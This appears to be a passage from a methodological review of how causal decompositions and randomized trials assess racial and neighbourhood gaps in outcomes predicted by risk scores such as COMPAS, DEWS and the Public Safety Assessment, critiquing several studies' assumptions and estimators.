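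COMPAS includes a substance abuse scale, so this trait is partly accounted for. Jacobs and Skeem also replaced the overall score with all 15 COMPAS subscales, and the average neighbourhood effects hardly changed. They did not report the same check for the finding about low-rated people, where it would have been more useful because the low third covers the widest range of raw COMPAS scores (2.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the moderate third and 1.6 for the high third). If people in poor areas have higher scores within the low third, those scores could explain their higher recidivism.

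Part of the effect of "disorder" could be an effect of policing. Drug offences made up 31 percent of the new offences in the study, and police find many of them by patrolling, so a neighbourhood may have many recorded drug crimes simply because police look for drugs there. An effect of policing would still count as context if the outcome is arrest, but cleaning up litter and graffiti would not remove it.

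Collider bias could also hide a neighbourhood effect. The COMPAS questionnaire covers financial problems, residential instability and social environment, so people from poor areas who receive low scores probably have fewer other problems, such as past arrests, than low-scoring people from rich areas. The sample also leaves out people without a mappable address in the city, many of them homeless, so it misses some of the people with the worst housing.

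Earlier research gives little support for a general neighbourhood effect at equal risk. In *Recidivism in Context*, Jacobs, Ashcraft and colleagues pooled studies of whether concentrated disadvantage predicts recidivism beyond other risk factors. The combined odds ratio was about 1.03 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15).

An average near zero could hide an effect on low-risk people. Jacobs and Skeem discuss four relevant earlier studies, all of which used criminal history or economic circumstances instead of a full risk score. In one, with 418,199 people on parole, local unemployment mattered more for those with short criminal records. Another, with 54,359 people, found no such pattern for neighbourhood disadvantage. The claim that neighbourhoods matter mainly for low-risk people is plausible, but it needs to be replicated with a full risk score.

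### Differences between and within schools in Wisconsin

In the Wisconsin study, Perdomo and colleagues asked what a student's own characteristics add to information about their surroundings, rather than what surroundings add to a score. They trained one model on features of schools and districts, such as school size, spending and local income. A second model also used individual features, such as test scores, attendance, race and disciplinary record. They tested both on about 40,000 students who were not in the training data.

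DEWS labelled about 11 percent of students high-risk, so Perdomo and colleagues compared the 11 percent with the worst predictions from each model. Of the students chosen by the model that used only their surroundings, 68 percent graduated on time, compared with 61 percent of those chosen by the model that also used individual features. Among students in the same school environment, individual characteristics such as race, gender and test scores were only weakly related to graduation.

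Perdomo and colleagues describe the seven-point difference as slight. Of every 100 students the individual model selected, 39 did not graduate, compared with 32 for the environmental model, so the individual model identified about a fifth more future non-graduates. Whether that matters depends on the help schools can offer. They assume that an intervention adds the same number of points to any student's chance of graduating unless that chance is already very high. Under that assumption, the students each model selects would benefit equally. If tutoring works best for students with particular problems, such as poor attendance, the individual model could be more useful.

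Selecting students by their surroundings also misses struggling students at good schools. One in ten students had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating according to the individual model but was not in the environmental model's high-risk group.

The strong differences between schools are consistent with a large effect of context but do not establish one. Poor families live in poor districts, and the environmental features include the racial and economic make-up of the student body. The model could predict well because these features indicate what kinds of students attend a school, even if the school itself made no difference. To separate the effect of schools from differences between their students, researchers would need to compare similar students at different schools.

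Dropout in Wisconsin is concentrated in a few schools but not confined to them. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools, with graduation rates near 70 percent, account for 10 percent of its dropouts. More than two thirds of the students at these five schools are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90 percent qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Raising the schools' graduation rates to the state average of 90 percent would prevent about two thirds of their dropouts, or roughly 7 percent of the state's total.

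#### The effect of the DEWS label

The Wisconsin data also allow an estimate of the score-mediated effect, which few studies of risk scores provide. DEWS used fixed cutoffs to turn a continuous score into a label of low, moderate or high risk. Students just above and just below a cutoff were nearly identical, but schools saw different labels for them, so a difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to the label and what schools did in response. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

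Perdomo and colleagues estimate that labeling a student high risk rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that labeling a student moderate risk rather than low risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimates apply only to students near the cutoffs, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

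Even these imprecise estimates limit how much of the racial gap in graduation the labels could explain. In 2019–20, more than 94 percent of white students and 75 percent of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time, a gap of about 19 percentage points. At the pessimistic end of both intervals, changing a student's label from low-risk to high-risk would reduce their chance of graduating by 4.7 percentage points. If the effect were similar away from the cutoffs, and schools had labelled every Black student high-risk and every white student low-risk, the labels would account for only a quarter of the gap. The best estimates imply that the labels narrowed the gap.

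Nobody can say which kind of help produced the possible benefit. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what the schools did in response.

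## Studies that estimate direct and indirect shares of a gap

The Wisconsin estimates limit how much of a racial gap one path, the risk label, could explain. Some researchers instead divide the whole gap among its paths. The COMPAS survival test checks whether a path is zero, while these studies estimate how many percentage points of the gap each path accounts for. To do this they assume a causal diagram, so their results depend on whether the diagram is correct.

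### Mortgage denials in New York

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) analysed applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0 percent of 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5 percent of 82,721 white applicants, a gap of 7.5 points. The study divides a slightly larger gap of 7.9 points into direct and indirect shares. This gap is larger because it was estimated from a sample of 30,000 applications and adjusted for the income and racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

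| Path from race to denial | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through all financial variables | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – debt relative to income | 2.4 | |
| – credit score | 1.6 | |
| – income | 1.4 | |
| – loan relative to property value | 0.7 | |

The study measures loan denials and does not follow borrowers to see who repays. The 1.6 points therefore cover only the first half of a score-mediated effect, which is the score's effect on the lender's decision. The study has no data on the second half, the decision's effect on the applicant. It also cannot show whether people's circumstances affect repayment at equal credit scores.

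#### Interventional effects

The assumed diagram adds an unmeasured variable *V*, such as inherited wealth, to the standard fairness model. Neighbourhood characteristics are confounders, the four financial variables are mediators, and *V* affects both the mediators and the lender's decision. Natural effects cannot be identified under this diagram because they depend on the finances each applicant would have had as a member of the other group.

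**Interventional effects** replace those unknown finances with a random draw from other people's. Let *D* be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. Let *W*₀ be finances drawn at random from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods, and let *W*₁ be the same for Black applicants.

- **Interventional direct effect:** E[*Y*(1, *W*₀)] − E[*Y*(0, *W*₀)]
- **Interventional indirect effect:** E[*Y*(1, *W*₁)] − E[*Y*(1, *W*₀)]

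The direct effect is the change in the denial rate when applicants' race changes from white to Black but their finances are still drawn from the white pool. The indirect effect is the change when all applicants are treated as Black and their finances are drawn from the Black pool instead of the white pool. Suppose lenders deny 8 percent of white applicants with strong finances and 20 percent of those with weak finances, and that both rates are 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants. If 80 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants have strong finances, the direct effect is 2 points and the indirect effect is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points.

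Rajamanickam estimates these quantities by combining a model that predicts denial with models that reweight applicants to make the groups' finances comparable. This type of estimator is called doubly robust because it should be right in large samples if either part is right. But the correction terms in the published formula have the opposite sign from the standard ones. If the software has the same mistake, the correction adds to errors in the denial model instead of removing them.

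#### Why the direct part is called a lower bound

Rajamanickam describes the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, assuming that weaker finances never reduce anyone's chance of denial. Under that assumption, Rajamanickam claims, the interventional direct effect cannot exceed the natural direct effect, which must therefore be at least 1.9 points.

The claim does not follow. If no *V* affects both finances and denial, the natural and interventional direct effects are equal. Otherwise, the interventional effect can be larger. Suppose half of applicants would have low debts if they were white and half would have high debts. At the debt level each applicant would have if white, being Black does not change their chance of denial, but at the opposite level it adds 4 percentage points. The natural direct effect is then zero. Random draws give half the applicants the opposite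 level, so the interventional direct effect is 2 points. This can happen even if higher debts never lower anyone's chance of denial.

The method also needs mediator exogeneity, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid that assumption. The paper's proof equates the denial rate that would result from assigning people certain finances with the denial rate among people who actually have them. Those rates can differ if *V* exists. Inherited wealth is a good example, since lenders may consider savings, which the data omit. If Black applicants have smaller savings than white applicants with the same recorded finances, the lenders' response to savings will look like a direct effect of race.

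The study includes a sensitivity check for unmeasured factors of this kind. To account for all of the 1.9 points, such a factor would need to be associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of at least 1.68. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.1 would be enough to account for the lower end of the interval.

The credit score figure is the least reliable in the table. The data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates when the lender made the loan and from the stated reasons for denial when it did not. The mediator is therefore partly derived from the outcome. If lenders charged Black borrowers higher rates than equally creditworthy white borrowers, the inferred scores would be too low for Black borrowers, and the estimate would attribute some discrimination to credit scores. The split among the four financial variables is also approximate, because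 Rajamanickam multiplied regression coefficients and scaled the products to add up to 6.1.

### Opposite paths in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studied deaths in hospital among intensive care patients. The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients, 38,736 of them Indigenous, at 181 hospitals. The American data cover 38,844 patients, 4,640 of them Black and the rest white, at one hospital in Boston.

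The analysis uses the standard fairness model, with age and sex as confounders. In Australia, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode is also a confounder. The mediators are the patient's health on arrival, the diagnosis and whether the admission was planned. The estimator, again a prediction model with a statistical correction, averages the direct and indirect effects over minority patients. For deaths, the direct effect is how many more or fewer of these patients would have died if they had belonged to the majority but arrived in the same state of health.

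| Difference in death rate, minority minus majority (points) | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Each path has the same sign in both countries, even though the totals have opposite signs. In a simple comparison, minority patients do worse in Australia and better in Boston. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also had worse chronic health and more unplanned admissions, which raised it. The Australian total is only 0.4 points because much larger effects nearly cancel.

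The share of a gap that runs through a mediator is meaningful only if all the paths push in the same direction. Here they push in opposite directions, and the indirect path amounts to 675 percent of the gap in Australia and about −160 percent in Boston.

Surprisingly, the direct path favours minority patients. In Australia, health on arrival is measured by a risk score, a standard prediction of the patient's chance of dying. This direct effect therefore means that Indigenous patients died less often than other patients with the same predicted risk and similar recorded characteristics. In the COMPAS records, by contrast, the disadvantaged group did worse at equal scores.

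Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains this, because the two minority populations have very different ancestry and the effect appears mainly in medical admissions, not surgical ones. They suspect the explanation is who reaches intensive care. Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, 79 percent more likely after emergency surgery, and 14 percent less likely after planned surgery. If poor access to family doctors lets minor problems grow until they need intensive care, Indigenous patients in intensive care will include more people whose underlying condition is mild.

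Suppose, for example, that 12 percent of severe cases and 3 percent of mild cases die in either group, and that the risk score does not distinguish severe from mild cases. Group A has good primary care, and 100 severe and 20 mild cases enter intensive care. Group B has poor primary care, and 100 of each enter. The death rate is 10.5 percent in group A and 7.5 percent in group B, so belonging to group B appears to protect patients. But patients in group B are no safer than equally ill patients in group A, and if the groups are the same size, group B has more deaths.

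Two further results fit this explanation. The protective effect tended to be stronger in combinations of age and admission type where Indigenous people's excess risk of admission was larger (correlation 0.45, 95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.68). Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care. Neither result is conclusive, because differences in disease prevalence could also produce higher admission rates.

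The most important assumption is therefore that selection into intensive care does not distort the comparison, but the researchers' own evidence suggests that it does. If they are right, poor conditions outside the hospital produce the direct effect, even though its sign is protective. An analyst who took the sign at face value would conclude that these conditions do no harm.

### Three estimates from the COMPAS records

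Researchers have also applied causal decompositions to COMPAS, but mostly to explain the scores and not what happened after scoring.

#### The part due to age

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, divided the spurious part of the racial difference between age and sex. They compared the rate of the outcome among white defendants with the rate that would result if everybody were white. The first rate was 2.6 points lower. To find out why, they changed the make-up of the white group in two steps:

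1. Give white defendants the sex ratio of all defendants, but let the men and women keep their own age distributions. The rate rises by 0.4 points.
2. Give them the ages of all defendants as well. The rate rises by another 2.2 points.

Age therefore accounts for about 85 percent of this spurious part. The calculation assumes that age and sex are the only confounders. The order of the steps matters in this diagram because sex comes before age. The full formula for the spurious part has a term for each group, and this calculation covers only the term for white defendants.

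The outcome, being "at high risk of re-offending within 2 years", could mean either the software's label or an actual new offence. If it is the label, the result explains part of the racial difference in scores. If it is a new offence, the result supports the suspicion that age contributes to racial gaps in rearrest, but does not show how much of that contribution remains when scores are equal.

#### Bounds that allow for hidden causes

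Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allowed for unmeasured common causes. The data then no longer determine a single value for each path, so the researchers calculated a range of values that fit the data. If all observed variables are categories, a limited number of hidden types can represent hidden causes of any form. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 types are enough. The researchers used a computer to repeatedly draw a way of dividing the defendants among these types, kept the draws consistent with the records and calculated the effects in each. The reported range contains the middle 95 percent of 4,000 draws.

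The outcome, a score above 5, was 25.4 percentage points more common among Black defendants than among all others. Rho and colleagues estimated the spurious part of this gap at 23.5 to 27.7 points and the direct and indirect effects of race at exactly zero.

Both effects are zero because the researchers' diagram has no path of arrows from race to the score, only hidden common causes of the two. The researchers chose the diagram with an algorithm that searches the data for variables that are independent of each other, then used background knowledge to settle the remaining links. Because the effects are fixed at zero rather than estimated, the spurious part has to equal the whole gap, and its narrow range mainly reflects sampling error. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the algorithm's search.

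When they allow for hidden causes, their results for age show a clear direction but leave the size of the effect almost unknown. If defendants over 30 had been younger but kept the same criminal records, the share with a high score would have been between 3 and 45 percentage points higher.

#### An effect of race on the score

In the law article *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use similar records but conclude the opposite, that race causes higher scores. They compared Black defendants with all others in 60,789 score records, using three methods. They gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of people, matched similar people, and used a causal forest, which compares people with similar characteristics using many decision trees. They report that Black defendants' scores are 12 to 19 percent higher than those of otherwise similar people.

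All three methods assume that the recorded characteristics include everything that affects the score and differs by race. The article says it controls for criminal history, but its list of variables, which includes sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, has no measure of prior arrests or convictions. If Black defendants have longer records, the methods would attribute the effect of those records to race. The list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which may depend on the score. If it does, adjusting for it could hide part of a real difference.

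The size of the difference is also uncertain. The estimates in the appendix range from 0.12 to 0.19, and the outcome listed there is the 1-to-10 score. If the estimates are points on that scale, the difference is only 3 to 5 percent of the average score of 3.6.

These two studies disagree about whether race affects the score because they treat unmeasured causes differently. Rho and colleagues attribute the whole racial difference to hidden common causes, such as where people live, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute to race whatever their recorded variables cannot explain. Both explanations fit the same gap, so the records are not enough to tell which is right.

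#### From the score to rearrest

We can infer little about rearrest from even a large effect of race on the score. In the four-variable diagram, that effect is the arrow from race (*D*) to the score (*M*), while the null hypothesis of no direct contextual effect is about the arrow from context (*U*) to rearrest (*Y*). Either arrow could exist without the other. For example, a prejudiced questionnaire could raise Black defendants' scores in a county where everyone returns to the same conditions, and an unprejudiced one could be used where conditions differ greatly.

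Even where officials act on the scores, the effect on rearrest may be small. Suppose a high score raises the chance of rearrest by 5 percentage points, as in the earlier worked example. If the share of people with high scores differed by 25 points between two racial groups, that difference would add only about 1.3 points to the gap in rearrest.

### Explaining a gap without an effect of race

The four-part decomposition by Yu and Elwert uses group membership only to sort people, so it avoids the dispute about whether race has effects. It needs assumptions about hidden causes only for the intermediate treatment, whereas mediation analysis needs them for both group membership and the mediator.

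They applied the method to income across generations, with a college degree as the treatment. They used data on 2,008 Americans who were 14 to 17 in 1979. Those whose parents were in the top 40 percent of incomes later ranked 21 percentiles higher in income than those whose parents were in the bottom 40 percent. By age 29, 34 percent of the richer group and 9 percent of the poorer group had a degree.

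| Part of the 21-percentile gap | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Baseline: would remain if nobody had a degree | nearly 90% |
| Prevalence: more degrees in the richer group | 15% |
| Effect: a different average benefit from a degree | not statistically significant |
| Selection: who gets a degree within each group | −7% |

The parts of the gap correspond to a sequence of imaginary policies. The first redistributes degrees at random within each group, which removes the selection part. The second raises the poorer group's graduation rate to the richer group's, which removes the prevalence part. The third abolishes degrees, which removes the effect part and leaves the baseline.

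The first policy would widen the gap by about 7 percent. Among people from poorer families, those who would benefit most from a degree were more likely to get one, while among people from richer families, they were less likely to. Random allocation would remove the poorer group's advantage. Comparing only graduation rates and average benefits would not have revealed it.

The results depend most on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both graduation and later income. Yu and Elwert adjust for about twenty characteristics, including test scores, parents' education and the respondent's own educational expectations. They calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to be about three times as strong as those expectations to reduce the prevalence part to zero. Loss to follow-up could also affect the estimates, because income data were missing for 22 percent of people.

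A second version of the method compares only people with the same value of some earlier characteristic. Among people with equal test scores at school, differences in graduation rates explain only 3 to 6 percent of the income gap. Much of the apparent effect of unequal access to college was tied to differences in earlier achievement.

This version would suit risk scores. A researcher could hold the COMPAS score equal and ask how much housing after release contributes to the racial gap in rearrest. Housing before arrest would not fit the method, because the characteristic held equal, here the score, must come before the treatment, and earlier housing may affect the score. The researcher would also need data on each person's housing and on whatever else affects both housing and rearrest.

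### Searching the data for direct causes

LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination) uses independence tests to search the data for the direct causes of an outcome, which are the variables with an arrow into it in a causal diagram. Researchers therefore don't have to draw the whole diagram in advance. If group membership still predicts the outcome after they adjust for the other direct causes, this is evidence that group membership affects the outcome directly.

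The search can work with some hidden variables elsewhere in the diagram, but the data must include every direct cause of the outcome. This requirement is hard to meet for rearrest, because the COMPAS records omit housing, work and policing, which are the causes in question. If poor housing leads to arrests and is more common among Black defendants, LD3 would count the effect of housing as a direct effect of race.

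The requirement is easier to meet when the outcome is the score itself, because the software computes the score only from its inputs. But ProPublica's files do not contain the defendants' answers to the questionnaire, so some direct causes of the score are still missing. The method is most useful to a vendor or an auditor with access to all the inputs.

### What a share adds to a rejected null

Estimated shares can help in choosing a remedy because they give the size and sign of each path's effect, which a *p*-value does not. In the New York mortgage study, even the upper end of the interval for the direct path, 3.6 points, is less than half of the gap. If the study's assumptions held, ending unequal treatment of financially similar applicants would leave most of the gap in place.

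Estimating shares can also reveal effects that a test of the total difference would miss. If large direct and indirect effects on intensive care deaths cancelled out, the total difference would be close to zero, but a decomposition would still give an estimate of each effect.

However, a rejected null is at least evidence against one of the assumptions behind it. A decomposition usually returns numbers even when its diagram is wrong, and readers can't detect the error from the numbers alone. The calculations behind the two incompatible accounts of race and the COMPAS score both ran without difficulty.

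## Experiments that change the score or the surroundings

Two incompatible accounts of race and the COMPAS score can fit the same records because nobody intervened to see what would change. Experiments can settle some of these disputes. In some experiments, officials see a risk score only in randomly chosen cases, which shows how the score affects decisions and outcomes. In others, researchers or outside events change people's surroundings after release, such as where they live, what they owe or what help they get.

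### Showing and hiding a score in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial risk score used in dozens of US jurisdictions. It uses age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates the risks of new criminal activity and of missing court from 1 to 6, and it flags people at elevated risk of violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

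From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave a printout to the court commissioner (the official who decides on bail), the prosecutor and the defence. Otherwise nobody in the courtroom saw it. Arrested people were not told which group they were in, so the printout could affect their later conduct only through officials' decisions. The trial therefore measures a score-mediated effect in the causal sense. It measures only what the score adds to the police affidavit and what the lawyers told the commissioner, which were available in both groups.

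*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Seeing the score changed commissioners' decisions modestly. Among people with a rating of 5 for new criminal activity, 45 percent received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the score and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less, which was more common when the commissioner saw the score. But 28 percent of people in the group with the score and 27 percent in the group without it had new criminal activity before their case closed. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

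*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, reports interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. They became more lenient where it recommended a signature bond and harsher where it recommended cash bail. These changes cancelled out, and about three quarters of people received signature bonds whether or not commissioners saw the recommendation.

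The average effect could therefore be zero even if the score had opposite effects on people with high and low scores. Those effects could change a racial gap if one group had more of the high scores. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found no significant change in racial differences among men in the interim data, but their counts are too small to rule one out. Without the score, 76 percent of white men and 71 percent of non-white men received signature bonds. With it, the figures were 73 and 70 percent. The gap narrowed by about 1 point, give or take about 9 points. The final report covers two and a half years of cases instead of one, so it is better evidence that the score did not change racial differences.

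Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons for the lack of any effect on conduct. The PSA may have been poor at telling higher-risk people from lower-risk people in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also deter few people. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

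The second explanation puts a rough limit on the score-mediated effect. Among people rated 5, showing the score moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5 percent of those 13 respond to bail, the score changes the conduct of fewer than one person in 100. This estimate leaves out people whom bail harms, but even if cash bail raised everyone's chance of a new arrest by 20 percentage points, the score would add 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 points among people rated 5, and less at ratings where it changed fewer decisions.

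The effect is small partly because commissioners were free to disagree. Their decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in about 30 percent of the interim cases where they had not seen the PSA and about 25 percent of those where they had, mostly because they were more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, including for non-white arrestees. The same score could have a larger effect in a court that deferred to it.

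### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the PSA covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, so a printed score may influence them more. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports decisions and new arrests for each combination of judge's decision and PSA recommendation, which allows a comparison with Dane County.

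| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| No cash bail, where the PSA recommended release without it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| No cash bail, where the PSA did not | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| New criminal activity | 27% | 28% | 16% | 17% |

The Dane County decisions in the table come from the interim data, and the last row comes from the final report. In Utah, new criminal activity means an arrest or citation within two years.

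The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, and seeing the PSA made them more lenient. The share of people released without cash bail rose by about 5 percentage points overall and by 8 points where the PSA recommended such release. This clear change in decisions again made little difference to what people did afterwards. The rate of new criminal activity was 0.8 points higher when judges saw the score, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.6 to 2.3 points.

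### Scores in admissions and child protection

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) varied which score officials saw, rather than whether they saw one, as in the two court trials. Admissions officers at a selective US university received a score from 1 to 10 with each application, predicting the applicant's chance of admission. The scores came from two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. A random draw decided which model's score the officers saw.

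When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not statistically significant. The confidence interval includes an increase of about 1 point, which would raise these applicants' chances by a quarter, since only about 4 percent of them were admitted. The effect was also not significant among underrepresented minorities or first-generation students.

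If officers relied on the scores, larger disagreements between the models should have produced larger effects. The published breakdown by size of disagreement has the wrong sign for applicants whom the first model rated higher. With the sign corrected, the benefit of a higher score still does not grow with the disagreement. The higher score helped applicants by about 2.4 points when the models were three steps apart, made almost no difference at four steps, and hurt them by about 4.3 points at five.

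The scores that officers might have seen differed by only two steps on average. Lee and colleagues note that officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but treated small differences as unimportant. The experiment cannot show what would happen if an applicant's score changed from 3 to 8.

Recordings of child welfare meetings give some idea of how officials reason about scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. A random subset of teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the child would be removed from home within two years.

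Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own judgment, they explained that the software put too much weight on a family's history and used no information about its present situation. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Teams saw the score in only some of the 207 cases, and a score can influence people who never mention it, so two is probably an undercount. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff were still getting used to it.

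Other trials in child protection found substantial effects. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised workers' access to a score as they decided whether to investigate 4,681 cases. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 percent and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The score did not detectably widen racial disparities.

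An observational study had a similar finding on race. Eiermann (2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk scores lowered the number of confirmed maltreatment cases by about 1 percent, mainly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. Counties chose whether to adopt the scores, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

In Dane County and Utah, the score changed decisions, but those decisions had little or no effect on outcomes. In the admissions experiment, there was little sign that the score changed decisions at all. In the two successful child protection trials, the score changed both decisions and outcomes, perhaps because an investigation can remove a child from danger while cash bail changes few people's behaviour.

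For pretrial courts, the trials suggest that little of a racial gap in new arrests is score-mediated in the causal sense. Nobody has run such a trial on COMPAS in Broward County, where judges may respond to the score differently. The trials also don't measure how much of a gap the score accounts for statistically.

### Moving away after Hurricane Katrina

Experiments that change people's surroundings are rarer, because a court can withhold a risk score more easily than it can move someone to another neighbourhood. In a 2009 study, the sociologist David Kirk used Hurricane Katrina as a natural experiment. The hurricane destroyed much of the housing in and around New Orleans in August 2005, so many people who left Louisiana's prisons afterwards could not go back to where they had lived.

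People who choose to move may be more determined to change their lives, so comparing movers with those who return home would be misleading. Kirk used the hurricane as an instrument, meaning an outside event that affects whether people move and is assumed to affect the outcome only through moving. Suppose the storm raised the share of released people who moved by 25 percentage points and the share returning to prison fell by 4 points. If moving is the only reason for the fall, it lowered the risk of returning to prison by 4 / 0.25 = 16 points among people who moved because of the storm.

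Kirk's actual estimate was close to this invented one. Moving to a different parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county, reduced the chance of returning to prison within a year by about 15 percentage points. The effect is large, but the assumption behind it is open to doubt because the storm also disrupted police departments, courts and employers. People can return to prison for a parole violation as well as a new crime, so some of the difference could come from how parole officers in different places respond to violations.

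In 2015 Kirk used the same disaster to study neighbourhoods instead of individuals. The storm changed how concentrated released prisoners were in each neighbourhood, and where they were more concentrated, more of them returned to prison. One person's outcome therefore depends partly on where other released prisoners live. A programme that moved everyone released from prison to the same new district might lose much of the benefit that individuals gained by moving.

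### Support and debt after release

Han and colleagues support their policy recommendations with a field experiment by the economists Marco Castillo, Sera Linardi and Ragan Petrie. The economists randomly offered some recently released people money for making three or five visits to a provider of reentry support. A control group received no such offer. The payments increased visits, and each extra visit reduced the chance of rearrest over the next three years by an estimated six percentage points. The estimate uses the random offer as an instrument, so it assumes that the money reduced rearrests only by increasing visits. It also applies only to people whom a payment persuades to attend.

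These results are relevant to the null hypothesis of no direct contextual effect (H0), even though the experiment did not hold a risk score fixed. Support that starts after scoring cannot work by changing the score. Because the offer of support was randomised, its average effect is a weighted average of its effects at each score, so a nonzero average means the effect is nonzero at some score. A programme that reduces rearrest therefore refutes the literal version of H0 for the people it serves, without any comparison between races. The average effect alone does not show at which scores context matters.

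Another experiment shows that surroundings can affect arrests without affecting conduct. In Oklahoma County, Oklahoma, researchers paid off or cancelled all criminal court fines and fees for a random subset of 606 people found guilty of misdemeanors. Those who got relief had fewer jail bookings after 21 months, and the difference lasted through 44 months. Indicators of lawbreaking did not change. People in the control group were rearrested more often because courts had issued warrants for unpaid debts.

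In this experiment, debt has a direct effect on arrest but not on reoffending. A group with less money to pay fines would have more bookings than another group with the same scores and conduct. Whether this contributes to the gap in Broward County depends on how its records classify arrests for unpaid fines, since the survival test counts only arrests for new criminal offences.

### Why a helpful programme may leave the gap unchanged

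None of this shows that surroundings explain a difference between groups. If support lowers rearrest by six points for both Black and white people, the gap between them stays the same. A condition that harms everyone equally contributes to a gap only if it is more common in one group. That contribution is the prevalence part of Yu and Elwert's decomposition.

Suppose unstable housing raises anyone's chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points, and that 40 percent of low-rated Black defendants and 30 percent of low-rated white defendants have unstable housing. Housing then contributes (0.40 − 0.30) × 10 = 1 point to the gap in rearrest rates. That would be about a fifth of the 5.3-point gap in the low COMPAS category, even though housing has a large effect on each person. A trial can estimate the 10-point effect, but the two housing percentages have to come from a survey of the defendants,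 which nobody has carried out in Broward County.

Effects averaged across all scores can also mislead. In Jacobs and Skeem's San Francisco study, neighbourhood conditions predicted recidivism mainly among low-scoring people. If that pattern is causal, a reentry programme that enrols mostly high-risk people would show little benefit and wrongly suggest that context doesn't matter for anyone. A programme that enrols mostly low-risk people would show a larger benefit than high-risk people would get.

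### A trial within score categories

A more direct test would randomise support among people who already have the same score:

1. Score everyone before release, and record the score whether or not officials see it.
2. Within each combination of score category and race, choose at random who is offered support, such as a rent subsidy.
3. Record each person's housing during follow-up, to check that the offer changed it.
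4. Measure new arrests, and if possible self-reported offending, in all groups.
5. Compare the racial gap among people offered support with the gap among those who were not.

The change in the gap equals the effect of support on Black participants minus its effect on white participants. Suppose that, among defendants rated low risk, 22.6 percent of Black defendants and 17.3 percent of white defendants are arrested again without support, as in the COMPAS records. Suppose also that support lowers these rates to 19 and 16.5 percent. The gap then falls from 5.3 to 2.5 points, so support removes about half of it.

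This comparison avoids several problems of the survival test. Support is assigned at random within each race and category, so other differences between people with equal scores cannot bias its estimated effect. Those differences contribute to the racial gap both with and without support, so they largely cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other.

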